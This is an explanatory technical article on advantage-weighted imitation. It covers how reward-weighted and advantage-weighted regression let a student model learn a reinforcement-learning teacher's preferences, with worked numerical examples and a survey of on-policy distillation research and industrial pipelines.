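# Advantage-weighted imitation: transferring reward preferences from a reinforcement-learning teacher to a student model

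## Teacher, student, reward and advantage

Advantage-weighted imitation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the recorded behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher has usually been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out, receives a number called a reward for each result, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Ordinary imitation gives every recorded example equal weight, while advantage-weighted imitation gives more weight to examples that went better than expected and less to those that went worse. The aim is for the student to learn what reinforcement learning led the teacher to favour, without copying the teacher's poor behaviour as strongly as its good behaviour.

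### Policies, returns and advantages

Researchers developed most of the vocabulary for robots and games before anyone applied it to language models. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the total of these rewards. Some tasks discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one for each step of delay. A state is the situation in which the agent acts. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one whole run of states and actions.

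For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A trajectory is one whole reply. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, so the return equals that reward.

Three further quantities describe how good a state or an action is under a given policy:

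Q(s,a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there

V(s) = the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy itself would take

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V is the value of the state and A is the advantage of the action. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions directly to language models in *When to Follow the Teacher*. They append a candidate token to the text so far, let the model finish the reply many times, and average the final rewards. The definitions imply that a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. An advantage is also specific to a policy, since a token that opens a difficult proof is a good choice only for a model that can complete the proof.

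In a small example, a teacher answers one prompt with one of four replies. Each reply counts as a single action, so its Q equals its reward.

| Reply | Teacher's probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The value of the prompt under the teacher's policy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from each reward gives the last column. The teacher gives its best reply, C, only one time in five, and gives the much worse B more often. This can happen even after reinforcement learning, because training adjusts the starting model's probabilities, and developers commonly penalize moving too far from that model.

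### Why plain imitation copies everything

The simplest way to learn from recorded behaviour is maximum likelihood, which chooses the student's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The student minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this as the standard form of learning from a fixed set of expert demonstrations. Roboticists call it behaviour cloning, and language-model developers call it supervised fine-tuning. When the demonstrations come from another model, it is usually called distillation. In 2015, DeepMind researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning by training one network to imitate agents that had each learned a different Atari game. They called the procedure policy distillation.

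Suppose the record holds 1,000 of the teacher's replies, 400 of them A, 300 B, 200 C and 100 D. The student then minimises

−[400 log π(A) + 300 log π(B) + 200 log π(C) + 100 log π(D)]

with the four probabilities adding up to one. Raising π(A) slightly improves the sum at a rate of 400/π(A), and the same goes for the other replies with their own counts. At the optimum these rates must all be equal, since otherwise the student could gain by moving probability from one reply to another. Equal rates mean probabilities proportional to the counts, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The student has become a copy of the teacher. It earns 0.5 on average and gives the worthless reply D one time in ten. Reward appears nowhere in the calculation, so a good habit and a bad one pass across at exactly the rate at which the teacher shows them.

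*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result token by token. At any point in a text the teacher wrote, the next token is a sample from the distribution the student should learn, so learning amounts to estimating token frequencies. Real students have limited capacity and data, so they only approximate that distribution. *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction to that technique by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

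How an imperfect student errs depends on how the training measures its distance from the teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]

where log is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when P and Q swap places. Forward KL puts the teacher first, KL(teacher‖student), and reverse KL puts the student first. Take a student that always gives reply A. Its reverse KL from the teacher is log(1/0.4), about 0.92. Its forward KL is infinite, because the student never gives three replies that the teacher does give. For a student that sometimes gives a fifth reply, one the teacher never produces, it is the reverse KL that becomes infinite.

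*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes forward KL as mode-covering, meaning that the student must give probability to everything the teacher does, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that the student can concentrate on part of the teacher's behaviour as long as it avoids what the teacher would not do. Fine-tuning on the teacher's replies minimises the forward KL. Neither divergence includes reward, and both reach zero only when the student copies the teacher exactly. A student able to match the teacher therefore earns 0.5 with either one.

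### The weighted loss and the five steps

The remedy is to multiply each term of the imitation loss by a weight:

L(θ) = −Σ w(s,a) log π_θ(a|s)

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, and the sum runs over the recorded pairs. Setting every weight to 1 gives plain imitation again. A weight of 2 has the same effect as recording the example twice, so the argument about counts still holds for positive weights, and the student's probabilities become proportional to frequency times weight. For instance, doubling only reply C's weight changes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of roughly 0.33, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.08. The student's average reward is now about 0.58, which is higher than the teacher's.

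Doubling C was arbitrary. A usable method has to obtain its weights from measured results, and the work falls into five steps.

1. Collect trajectories. In the example these are the 1,000 replies.
2. Score them. The score may come from a program that checks answers, from human ratings, from a model trained to imitate such ratings, or from the teacher itself.
3. Subtract a baseline, the number that stands for "as good as expected". The natural choice is the value, 0.5 in the example. Where nobody knows the value, the average reward of other replies to the same prompt can replace it.
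4. Turn the advantages into weights. Exponential weights, exp(A/β), are always positive, while signed weights use the advantage itself, so that training makes poor replies less likely.
5. Fit the student by minimising the weighted loss.

### The teacher's trajectories or the student's

The first step involves an implicit choice that matters a good deal for long trajectories. A record of the teacher's behaviour contains only the states that the teacher reached. Once the student acts on its own, a small error can take it into a state missing from the record, where its next action is more likely to also be wrong.

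*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of its own. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes, against 0.1 if each slip stayed isolated. The bound grows with the square of T because both the chance of an early slip and the number of steps it can spoil grow with T. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's slips.

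On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The student writes a reply, and the teacher computes the probability it assigns to each token in that reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and imitating the teacher's trajectories to watching a grandmaster play in positions that a novice never reaches. It compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move of one's own games.

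The method fits the general loss. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, write it as minus the sum of A_t log π(y_t|s_t) over the tokens y_t of the student's reply, where

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t|s_t) − log π_student(y_t|s_t)

and the training step treats A_t as a fixed number. A token that the teacher finds more probable than the student does gets a positive weight, and one that it finds less probable gets a negative weight. Zhao and colleagues call A_t an advantage, as do most papers on the method, and Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, go a step further and read the teacher's log-probability as a reward.

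This advantage can conflict with the one defined earlier. Suppose a student in the running example starts by giving each of the four replies with probability 0.25, for an average reward of 0.45. The formula gives weights of 0.47 for A, 0.18 for B, −0.22 for C and −0.92 for D. Training therefore makes the student more likely to give B, which earns 0.2, and less likely to give C, the best reply, which earns 1.0. The student's average reward still rises to the teacher's 0.5, because A becomes more likely and D less likely.

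### How much the student's own samples help

Theory no longer supports a blanket preference for them. As Sriraman and colleagues recount, Foster and colleagues later showed that maximum-likelihood imitation avoids the growth with T if the student can represent the expert's policy and the total reward stays bounded. Sriraman and colleagues then study a slightly noisy expert, which follows a good policy most of the time but takes an action from some other distribution with probability η at each step. To match the clean policy from recorded trajectories alone, the learner needs a number of samples that grows like (1−η)^(−T), a factor that exceeds 20,000 when η is 1% and T is 1,000 steps. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert about states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially with T. The simplest version of the analysis assumes that the learner knows the noise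 exactly, which no developer does. Still, the noisy expert is a reasonable description of a language model that reasons well but occasionally samples a bad token.

Piskorz and colleagues distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, independently varying the source of the trajectories, the order of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's samples and 73% with the teacher's. The order of the KL made a larger difference, as forward KL gave 71–73% in every configuration while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The student's samples worked better than the teacher's on harder variants of the arithmetic task, but this difference did not reliably last after a later round of reinforcement learning.

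Zhao and colleagues tested a compromise in which the student writes its replies once, before training, and that fixed set is reused throughout. This did better than standard on-policy distillation, which draws new samples continually, in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. In one of those 14 pairs, the teacher scored 62.1% on a set of competition maths problems, and the student scored 18.3% before distillation. The student reached 44.9% with fresh samples and 57.4% with the fixed ones. The gap was widest where the teacher and student initially assigned very different probabilities to tokens. Fresh samples from such a student grew longer during training and came to include text that the teacher would rarely write, for which the teacher's scores were unreliable. For a pair with similar token probabilities from the start, both methods reached 74.1%.

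The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In two pairs, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the student's fixed replies with the teacher's, and the results got worse, so it mattered that the states came from the student, even if they were out of date. Their loss is a form of reverse KL, which Piskorz and colleagues found depends on student samples. With forward KL, the teacher's samples worked about as well as the student's on most of their measures and took less compute.

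### On-policy distillation in large-scale training

Developers adopted on-policy distillation largely because it takes little compute. A reward at the end of a long reply gives one number for thousands of tokens, whereas a teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the team behind Qwen3, a family of open models. Starting from a similar fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. These GPU hours exclude training the teacher, which a laboratory has to do at least once.

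The main industrial use today is to merge several specialists into one model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek first trains a separate model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then uses on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers to train a single student. This step entirely replaces the stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks in DeepSeek's previous pipeline. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each teacher. The weights reflect the importance of each teacher's domain, so they do not distinguish good replies from bad ones. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because it judged that using only the sampled token makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training.

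Xiaomi uses a similar pipeline, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare with alternatives in *MOPD*. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from one 30-billion-parameter starting model, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement a single student recovered. On-policy distillation recovered 94% on average, reinforcement learning on all three domains at once recovered 88%, and fine-tuning on the specialists' recorded trajectories recovered 82%. Fine-tuning worked well for instruction following but worst for software engineering, where it recovered 65%. They also applied the pipeline to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

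*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models whose developers have merged specialists this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with only two teachers, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, so the same method transfers both mathematical skill and preferences about how to behave.

The losses that DeepSeek and Ma and colleagues give for the merging stage do not include reward. Reward was used earlier, to train each specialist, and the student then imitates the specialist as it is. That works well when the teacher is better than the student at everything that matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher weaker than its student. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and reinforcement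 learning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher to 51.3%. Matching the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%. Feng, Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the teacher's final policy, which mixes what reinforcement learning taught it with the limits of a small model. They transfer only the policy shift, which is the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher's log-probabilities.

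## From reward-weighted to advantage-weighted regression

Weighted imitation grew out of reinforcement learning research, much of it in robotics. Its first weights were proportional to the reward. The later exponential weights, exp(A/β), follow from the more precise aim of improving on the recorded behaviour as much as possible while staying within a set distance of it.

### Treating rewards as probabilities

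In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a learning rule called the relative payoff procedure, which makes an action's new probability equal to its share of the total payoff. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under some conditions this rule is certain to raise the average return, even though a single step can change the parameters a great deal. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between an E-step, which computes a weight for each data point under the current model, and an M-step, which refits the model to the weighted data.

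Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalised this approach to robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques. They approximate a policy's average reward by a sum over recorded state-action pairs:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a_i|s_i) u(r_i)

The function u turns each reward into a positive number, which is necessary because the derivation treats the terms of the sum as unnormalized probabilities and then takes logarithms.

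The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximise. Jensen's inequality helps here, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For any weights q(i) that are positive and add up to one, it gives

log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(i) [log π_θ(a_i|s_i) + log u(r_i) − log q(i)]

The E-step sets q(i) proportional to π_θ(a_i|s_i) u(r_i), which makes the two sides equal at the current parameters. The M-step then keeps q fixed and maximises the right-hand side over θ. Only the first term in the brackets contains the new θ, so this amounts to maximising Σ q(i) log π_θ(a_i|s_i), which is weighted imitation. The two sides were equal before the M-step and the left can never be smaller than the right, so the average reward cannot fall.

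The four replies from the running example illustrate both steps, with u equal to the reward. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0.24 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for D. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives weights of 0.48, 0.12, 0.40 and 0. The M-step sets the student's probabilities to these weights. The right-hand side of the inequality rises from log 0.5 to about log 0.645, so the student's average reward must be at least about 0.645, and it is in fact 0.712.

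If the recorded pairs are samples from the current policy, likely actions already appear more often in the record, and each sample's weight is simply u(r_i) divided by the sum of all the u(r_i). Peters and Schaal use a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution, with a mean that is linear in some features of the state. The log-probability of an action then falls with its squared distance from the mean, and the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution:

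θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Here Φ contains the features of the recorded states, Y contains the recorded actions, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, which is why the method is called reward-weighted regression. Peters and Schaal chose an exponential function for u and re-estimated its steepness in every round. In a test with a one-dimensional state and action, re-estimating the steepness made learning four times as fast as keeping it fixed.

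Peters and Schaal used the method to find motor commands that move a robot's hand along a desired path. Many different commands produce the same hand movement, and the reward favours those that take little effort. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the optimum they had calculated from a model of the arm. A simulated arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed the path almost as well, although its commands were further from the optimum. Both arms needed initial data from random movements.

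### Putting the advantage in the exponent

In the arm task, each command produces an immediate reward. When an action's main effects come later, the immediate reward is a poor measure of the action's quality. In 2008, Neumann and Peters addressed this problem in *Fitted Q-iteration by Advantage Weighted Regression* by weighting actions by their advantage, which accounts for future rewards.

They started from fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns Q from a fixed record of experience. Each round sets a target for every recorded action, equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and fits a new Q to those targets. Finding the best action is easy with four replies but expensive with several continuous torques, and always taking the maximum can make learning unstable. Neumann and Peters replaced the maximum with an average that favours good actions, using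 the weights

exp(τ (A − m)/σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in that state. They also showed that a weighted regression on the recorded actions can estimate this average, so the algorithm never has to search over actions.

τ sets how greedy the policy is, and τ/σ plays the role of 1/β. In the running example, m is zero and σ is about 0.33, so τ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.33. Dividing by σ puts all states on a common scale, so a single τ makes the policy equally selective in every state. The drawback is that a prompt whose replies differ by a hundredth of a point gets weights as uneven as one whose replies differ by a whole point.

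Neumann and Peters tested the method on simulated control tasks. In one, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The method did about as well as a version of fitted Q-iteration that used decision trees and searched for the best action, but it took much less computation and produced smoother torques. In a harder task with a two-link pendulum, the tree-based version learned faster, but the advantage-weighted method ended with the better policy.

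### Improving on recorded behaviour within a KL limit

The modern form comes from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They call the policy that produced the record μ and look for a new policy π that improves on it as much as possible. An identity from earlier work by Kakade and Langford expresses this improvement in terms of μ's advantages:

J(π) − J(μ) = the expected discounted sum of A^μ(s_t,a_t) along π's trajectories

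This holds because the average advantage of an action is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where γ is the discount factor. When we add these terms along a trajectory, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The rewards minus the value of the first state remain, which is π's return minus the return expected from μ.

The identity involves the states that π will visit, which nobody knows before training it. Peng and colleagues substitute the states in μ's record. This is a good approximation only if π stays close to μ, so they limit the KL divergence between the two:

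maximise the average of Σ π(a|s) A(s,a) over μ's states

subject to the average of KL(π‖μ) over those states being at most ε

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a penalty with a price β. For a single state, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) A(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/μ(a)] + α(1 − Σ π(a))

where the last term makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

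A(a) − β log π(a) + β log μ(a) − β − α = 0

Solving for π(a) and collecting everything that does not depend on the action into one constant, Z, gives the target policy:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

For a few replies, a calculator can produce π* directly. For a neural network, Peng and colleagues choose the parameters that minimise KL(π*‖π_θ), averaged over the recorded states. The part of this divergence that depends on θ is −Σ π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s). The recorded actions already occur with frequencies μ(a|s), so only the exponential factor has to be added, and the loss becomes

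L(θ) = −Σ exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)

summed over the record. This is the weighted loss with w = exp(A/β).

This derivation constrains the policy with a reverse KL, which rules out actions that μ never takes, and then fits the policy to the target with a forward KL, as in plain imitation.

Strictly, the fit should also divide each weight by Z(s), but Peng and colleagues omit this division. A network that can match the target exactly in every state learns the same policy either way. A smaller network has to trade off accuracy between states, and without the division the fit gives more weight to states with a large Z, where the advantages differ most.

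### What β does to the four replies

With the teacher as μ and β = 0.5, the weights are exp(0.2) = 1.22 for A, exp(−0.6) = 0.55 for B, exp(1) = 2.72 for C and exp(−1) = 0.37 for D. Multiplying them by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.489, 0.165, 0.544 and 0.037. These products sum to Z = 1.234, and dividing each by Z gives the target. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from teacher |
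|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.419 | 0.211 | 0.313 | 0.058 | 0.606 | 0.05 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.133 | 0.441 | 0.030 | 0.705 | 0.20 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.035 | <0.001 | 0.964 | <0.001 | 0.985 | 1.43 |

A very large β makes all the weights nearly equal, which reduces the method to plain imitation. As β approaches zero, the target gives only the best reply the teacher can produce.

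The derivation also shows that β is the minimum gain in reward, per unit of KL, for which the target moves further from the teacher. At β = 0.5, the target moves until a further small step would bring less than 0.5 of reward per unit of KL. For this prompt, that happens at a KL of 0.20, so setting the limit ε to 0.20 gives the same target as setting β to 0.5. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, β must also be ten times larger to keep the target the same.

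The ratio of two replies' target probabilities depends on both how often the teacher gives each reply and their advantages. Reply C's advantage exceeds A's by 0.4, so at β = 0.5 its odds relative to A increase by a factor of exp(0.8), about 2.2. But the teacher gives A twice as often as C, so the target still gives A 40% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(4), about 55, and the teacher's original frequencies hardly matter.

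### The algorithm and its results

Peng and colleagues designed the method for a single agent that learns from its own past. Each round has the same structure:

1. The current policy acts, and its trajectories go into a replay buffer, a store that discards its oldest entries when full.
2. A value network learns to predict the returns in the buffer.
3. The policy network trains on the buffer's actions, each weighted by exp((return − predicted value)/β).

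In most of their experiments, each round added about 2,000 steps to a buffer of 50,000. They kept β at 0.05 throughout instead of solving for the value that matches a chosen KL limit. They also capped the weights at 20 because very large weights can disrupt training.

The baseline matters when a single network has to handle many prompts, although it cancels out within any one prompt when the probabilities are normalised. Suppose the teacher's average reward is 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.5 on a hard one, with β = 0.1. Without a baseline, a reply with exactly the average reward gets a weight of exp(9) on the easy prompt and exp(5) on the hard one, so the network would put about 55 times more emphasis on the easy prompt even though neither reply is better than expected. With the baseline, both weights are 1.

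With a replay buffer, μ becomes a mixture of all the past policies in the buffer, and the new policy has to stay close to that mixture. The right baseline is then an average of the past policies' values, weighted by how often each policy visits the state. A single value network trained on the whole buffer estimates this average. The same argument would apply to a record that combines several teachers.

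Peng and colleagues compared the method with others on simulated bodies learning to move. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, learns from fresh data, while SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses old data. The figures are final returns averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Reward-weighted | PPO | SAC | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
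| Half-cheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| Walker | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |

The gap between the first and last columns is large for two algorithms with such similar losses. Peng and colleagues removed one component at a time to find its source, and the replay buffer and the baseline mattered most. Training only on the latest policy's data was unstable, possibly because the network overfitted to a small sample, and removing the baseline clearly lowered performance. They also varied the buffer size from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers made training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower, because the new policy must stay close to a mixture that changes slowly.

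In a second set of tasks, simulated characters had to reproduce motion-capture recordings, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. On a humanoid cartwheel, advantage weighting scored 0.78, PPO 0.76 and the older reward-weighting method 0.03. On a dog trot, all three scored 0.86, so reward weighting fails only on some tasks.

### From one agent to a teacher and a student

The derivation also holds when μ and π are different models, rather than the same model at different times. If μ is the teacher, the student learns a reweighted version of the teacher's policy, in which each action's log-probability is shifted by A/β minus a constant. The developer needs samples of the teacher's behaviour and estimates of the teacher's own advantages for those samples. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, because the action frequencies in the samples approximate them.

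Peng and colleagues tested this case directly. They recorded a million steps from each of several SAC-trained policies, then trained new policies on the recordings with no further access to the task. The advantage-weighted students matched or beat the policies that had produced the data. They also did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated algorithms designed for fixed datasets. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms did poorly, often worse than plain imitation. One reason is that algorithms built on Q can learn to choose actions that are missing from the recordings, for which their estimates are unreliable, while weighted imitation trains only on recorded actions.

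Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) proved in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that advantage-weighted regression converges to a copy of the recorded behaviour when every state in the record occurs with only one action. If a prompt has one recorded reply, a sufficiently flexible student minimises the loss by giving that reply with certainty, whether its weight is 148 or 0.007. Positive weights can only shift probability between recorded alternatives.

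To demonstrate the problem, they built a game in which an agent flips one of N bits at each of five steps. It gains a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and loses one for the reverse. Advantage-weighted regression began to deteriorate at 8 bits, with only 1,280 possible states. With 20 to 30 bits, the agent struggled to flip a single zero. Their variant learns Q and compares several sampled actions in each state, and it still performed well with 30 bits. After a million steps on the simulated walker, it scored 4,558, compared with 1,668 for the original.

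This appears to conflict with Peng and colleagues' success on fixed recordings, since exact states almost never repeat in continuous control. The likely explanation is that the theorem describes a network that fits every recorded state separately, while a real network responds similarly to similar states, so actions from neighbouring states compete. A developer who wants to pass on preferences between replies can avoid relying on similarity between states by recording several of the teacher's replies to each prompt.

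Other methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and turn it into a weight. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) introduced MARWIL, which applies advantage weights to recordings from an unknown policy and has a bound on the improvement. AWAC (Nair and colleagues, 2020) replaces the observed returns with a learned Q-function, as Kozakowski and colleagues explain. Critic-regularised regression, also from 2020, learns a distribution of returns and allows weight functions other than the exponential.

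### What is proved about convergence

If a developer repeats the procedure, with each student producing the record for the next, the hope is that it ends at the best possible policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved this for the original method, in which the weight is the return itself. Each round then replaces the policy by

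π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s)

For the four replies, this gives the probabilities computed earlier, 0.48, 0.12, 0.40 and 0. With a single decision, the gain in average reward equals the variance of Q under the old policy divided by V. Here the gain is 0.106/0.5 = 0.212, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.712. A variance cannot be negative, so a round never makes the policy worse. Progress stops only when all the actions the policy still takes are equally good.

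The proof assumes that rewards are strictly positive, that the initial policy gives every action some probability, that Q and V are known exactly, and that the policy can take any form. Neural networks trained on samples do not meet the last two conditions. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive, but this slows learning. Adding 1 to the rewards of the four replies raises V to 1.5 and reduces the first-round gain to 0.071.

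*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extended the result. Success conditioning keeps only the successful trajectories and imitates them. By Bayes' rule, this produces the same update as reward-weighted regression when rewards are 0 or 1. Brun and Sun allow some rewards to be zero, as long as the initial policy has a positive value in every state, and they do not require that policy to take every action. The procedure then converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes, so more rounds cannot produce a reply that the first teacher never gives.

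They also calculate how many rounds this takes. For a single decision, the number grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. In the running example, their bound guarantees an average within 0.01 of the maximum after 12 rounds, and direct calculation shows that 9 are enough. For tasks with many steps and discounted rewards, the bound grows as a power of 1/(the permitted error), and the exponent can be very large. Standard planning algorithms converge much faster when Q is known exactly. It is still unknown how many samples are needed when Q has to be estimated.

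The slow pace has an advantage, which Russo (2026) made precise in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Success conditioning also solves a constrained improvement problem, but the constraint limits the χ² divergence, the sum of (new − old)²/old over the actions, and the data determine the limit. The relative improvement in average reward always equals this divergence. For the four replies, the average reward rises by 42.4%, and the χ² divergence is 0.106/0.25 = 0.424. An exact update therefore cannot lower the average reward, and if it raises the reward only slightly, the policy also changes only slightly, which a developer can observe.

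These proofs do not carry over to exponential weights when returns are partly random. Peters and Schaal had claimed that a suitable increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.67. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, which corresponds to β of about 0.91, the safe action gets a weight of 3, while the gamble gets 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3.67. A teacher that chose equally between the two would earn 0.83 on average. Its student would pick the gamble 55% of the time and average 0.82, slightly less than a plain copy of the teacher.

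Subtracting a baseline does not help, because it scales both weights by the same factor. Averaging each action's returns before taking the exponential keeps the actions in the right order. Peng and colleagues use a single trajectory for each recorded action and acknowledge that this biases the weights, but they found that the method still worked well in their experiments. With exact averages and a single decision, one round of exponential weighting cannot lower the average reward at any β, because it moves probability towards actions with higher Q.

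## Exponential, filtered and signed weights

Exponential weights are the exact solution to the problem of improving on the recorded behaviour as much as possible within a KL limit. Developers also use simpler weights. Some keep only the good replies, while others weight each reply by its advantage, which can be negative. The choice matters most for replies that did worse than expected.

### Weights that are never negative

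With exponential weights, every recorded reply remains an example to imitate. In the running example with β = 0.5, the worthless reply D has a weight of 0.37, so each of its 100 recorded copies still pushes the student towards giving D. But D's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.03, because probabilities must add up to one and the 200 copies of C push about 15 times as hard in total. The same competition can lower the probability of a good reply. A has a positive advantage and a weight of 1.22, but the average weight is 1.23, so A's probability falls from 0.400 to 0.396.

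Filtering gives a weight of 1 to every reply above a threshold and 0 to the rest. If the threshold is an advantage of zero, filtering keeps the 400 copies of A and the 200 copies of C, so the student learns to give A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. Success conditioning is the special case in which rewards are 0 or 1.

| Weights | On A, B, C, D | Student's probabilities | Average reward | KL from teacher |
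|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 1.22, 0.55, 2.72, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.13, 0.44, 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, β = 0.29 | 1.41, 0.36, 5.61, 0.18 | 0.31, 0.06, 0.62, 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Filtered | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33, 0 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

At about the same distance from the teacher, exponential weights give a reward of 0.82 and filtering gives 0.73. Filtering removes B and D completely, but the student still gives A twice as often as C, as the teacher does, because filtering discards the information that C is much better. However, filtering needs no temperature, and no single example can dominate the loss. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, each copy of C has a weight of 148 and each copy of A has a weight of 2.7.

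### A softmax over eight teacher replies

A third kind of positive weight compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, used it in a method called AdvDistill. A teacher with 7 billion parameters writes eight replies to each prompt, and a program scores them. A correct reply in the requested format earns between 2 and 3 points and a wrong one between 0 and 1, with shorter replies scoring higher in both cases. Padarha keeps a prompt only if at least one of its replies is correct. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the weight is a softmax:

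w_i = exp(A_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(A_j/τ)

Subtracting the mean has no effect within a prompt, because any baseline cancels when exponential weights are normalised. Dividing by the standard deviation σ does matter, as it did for Neumann and Peters, because it makes the effective temperature here τσ. The softmax also makes the weights for each prompt sum to one, so every prompt counts equally. This restores the division by Z(s) that Peng and colleagues leave out.

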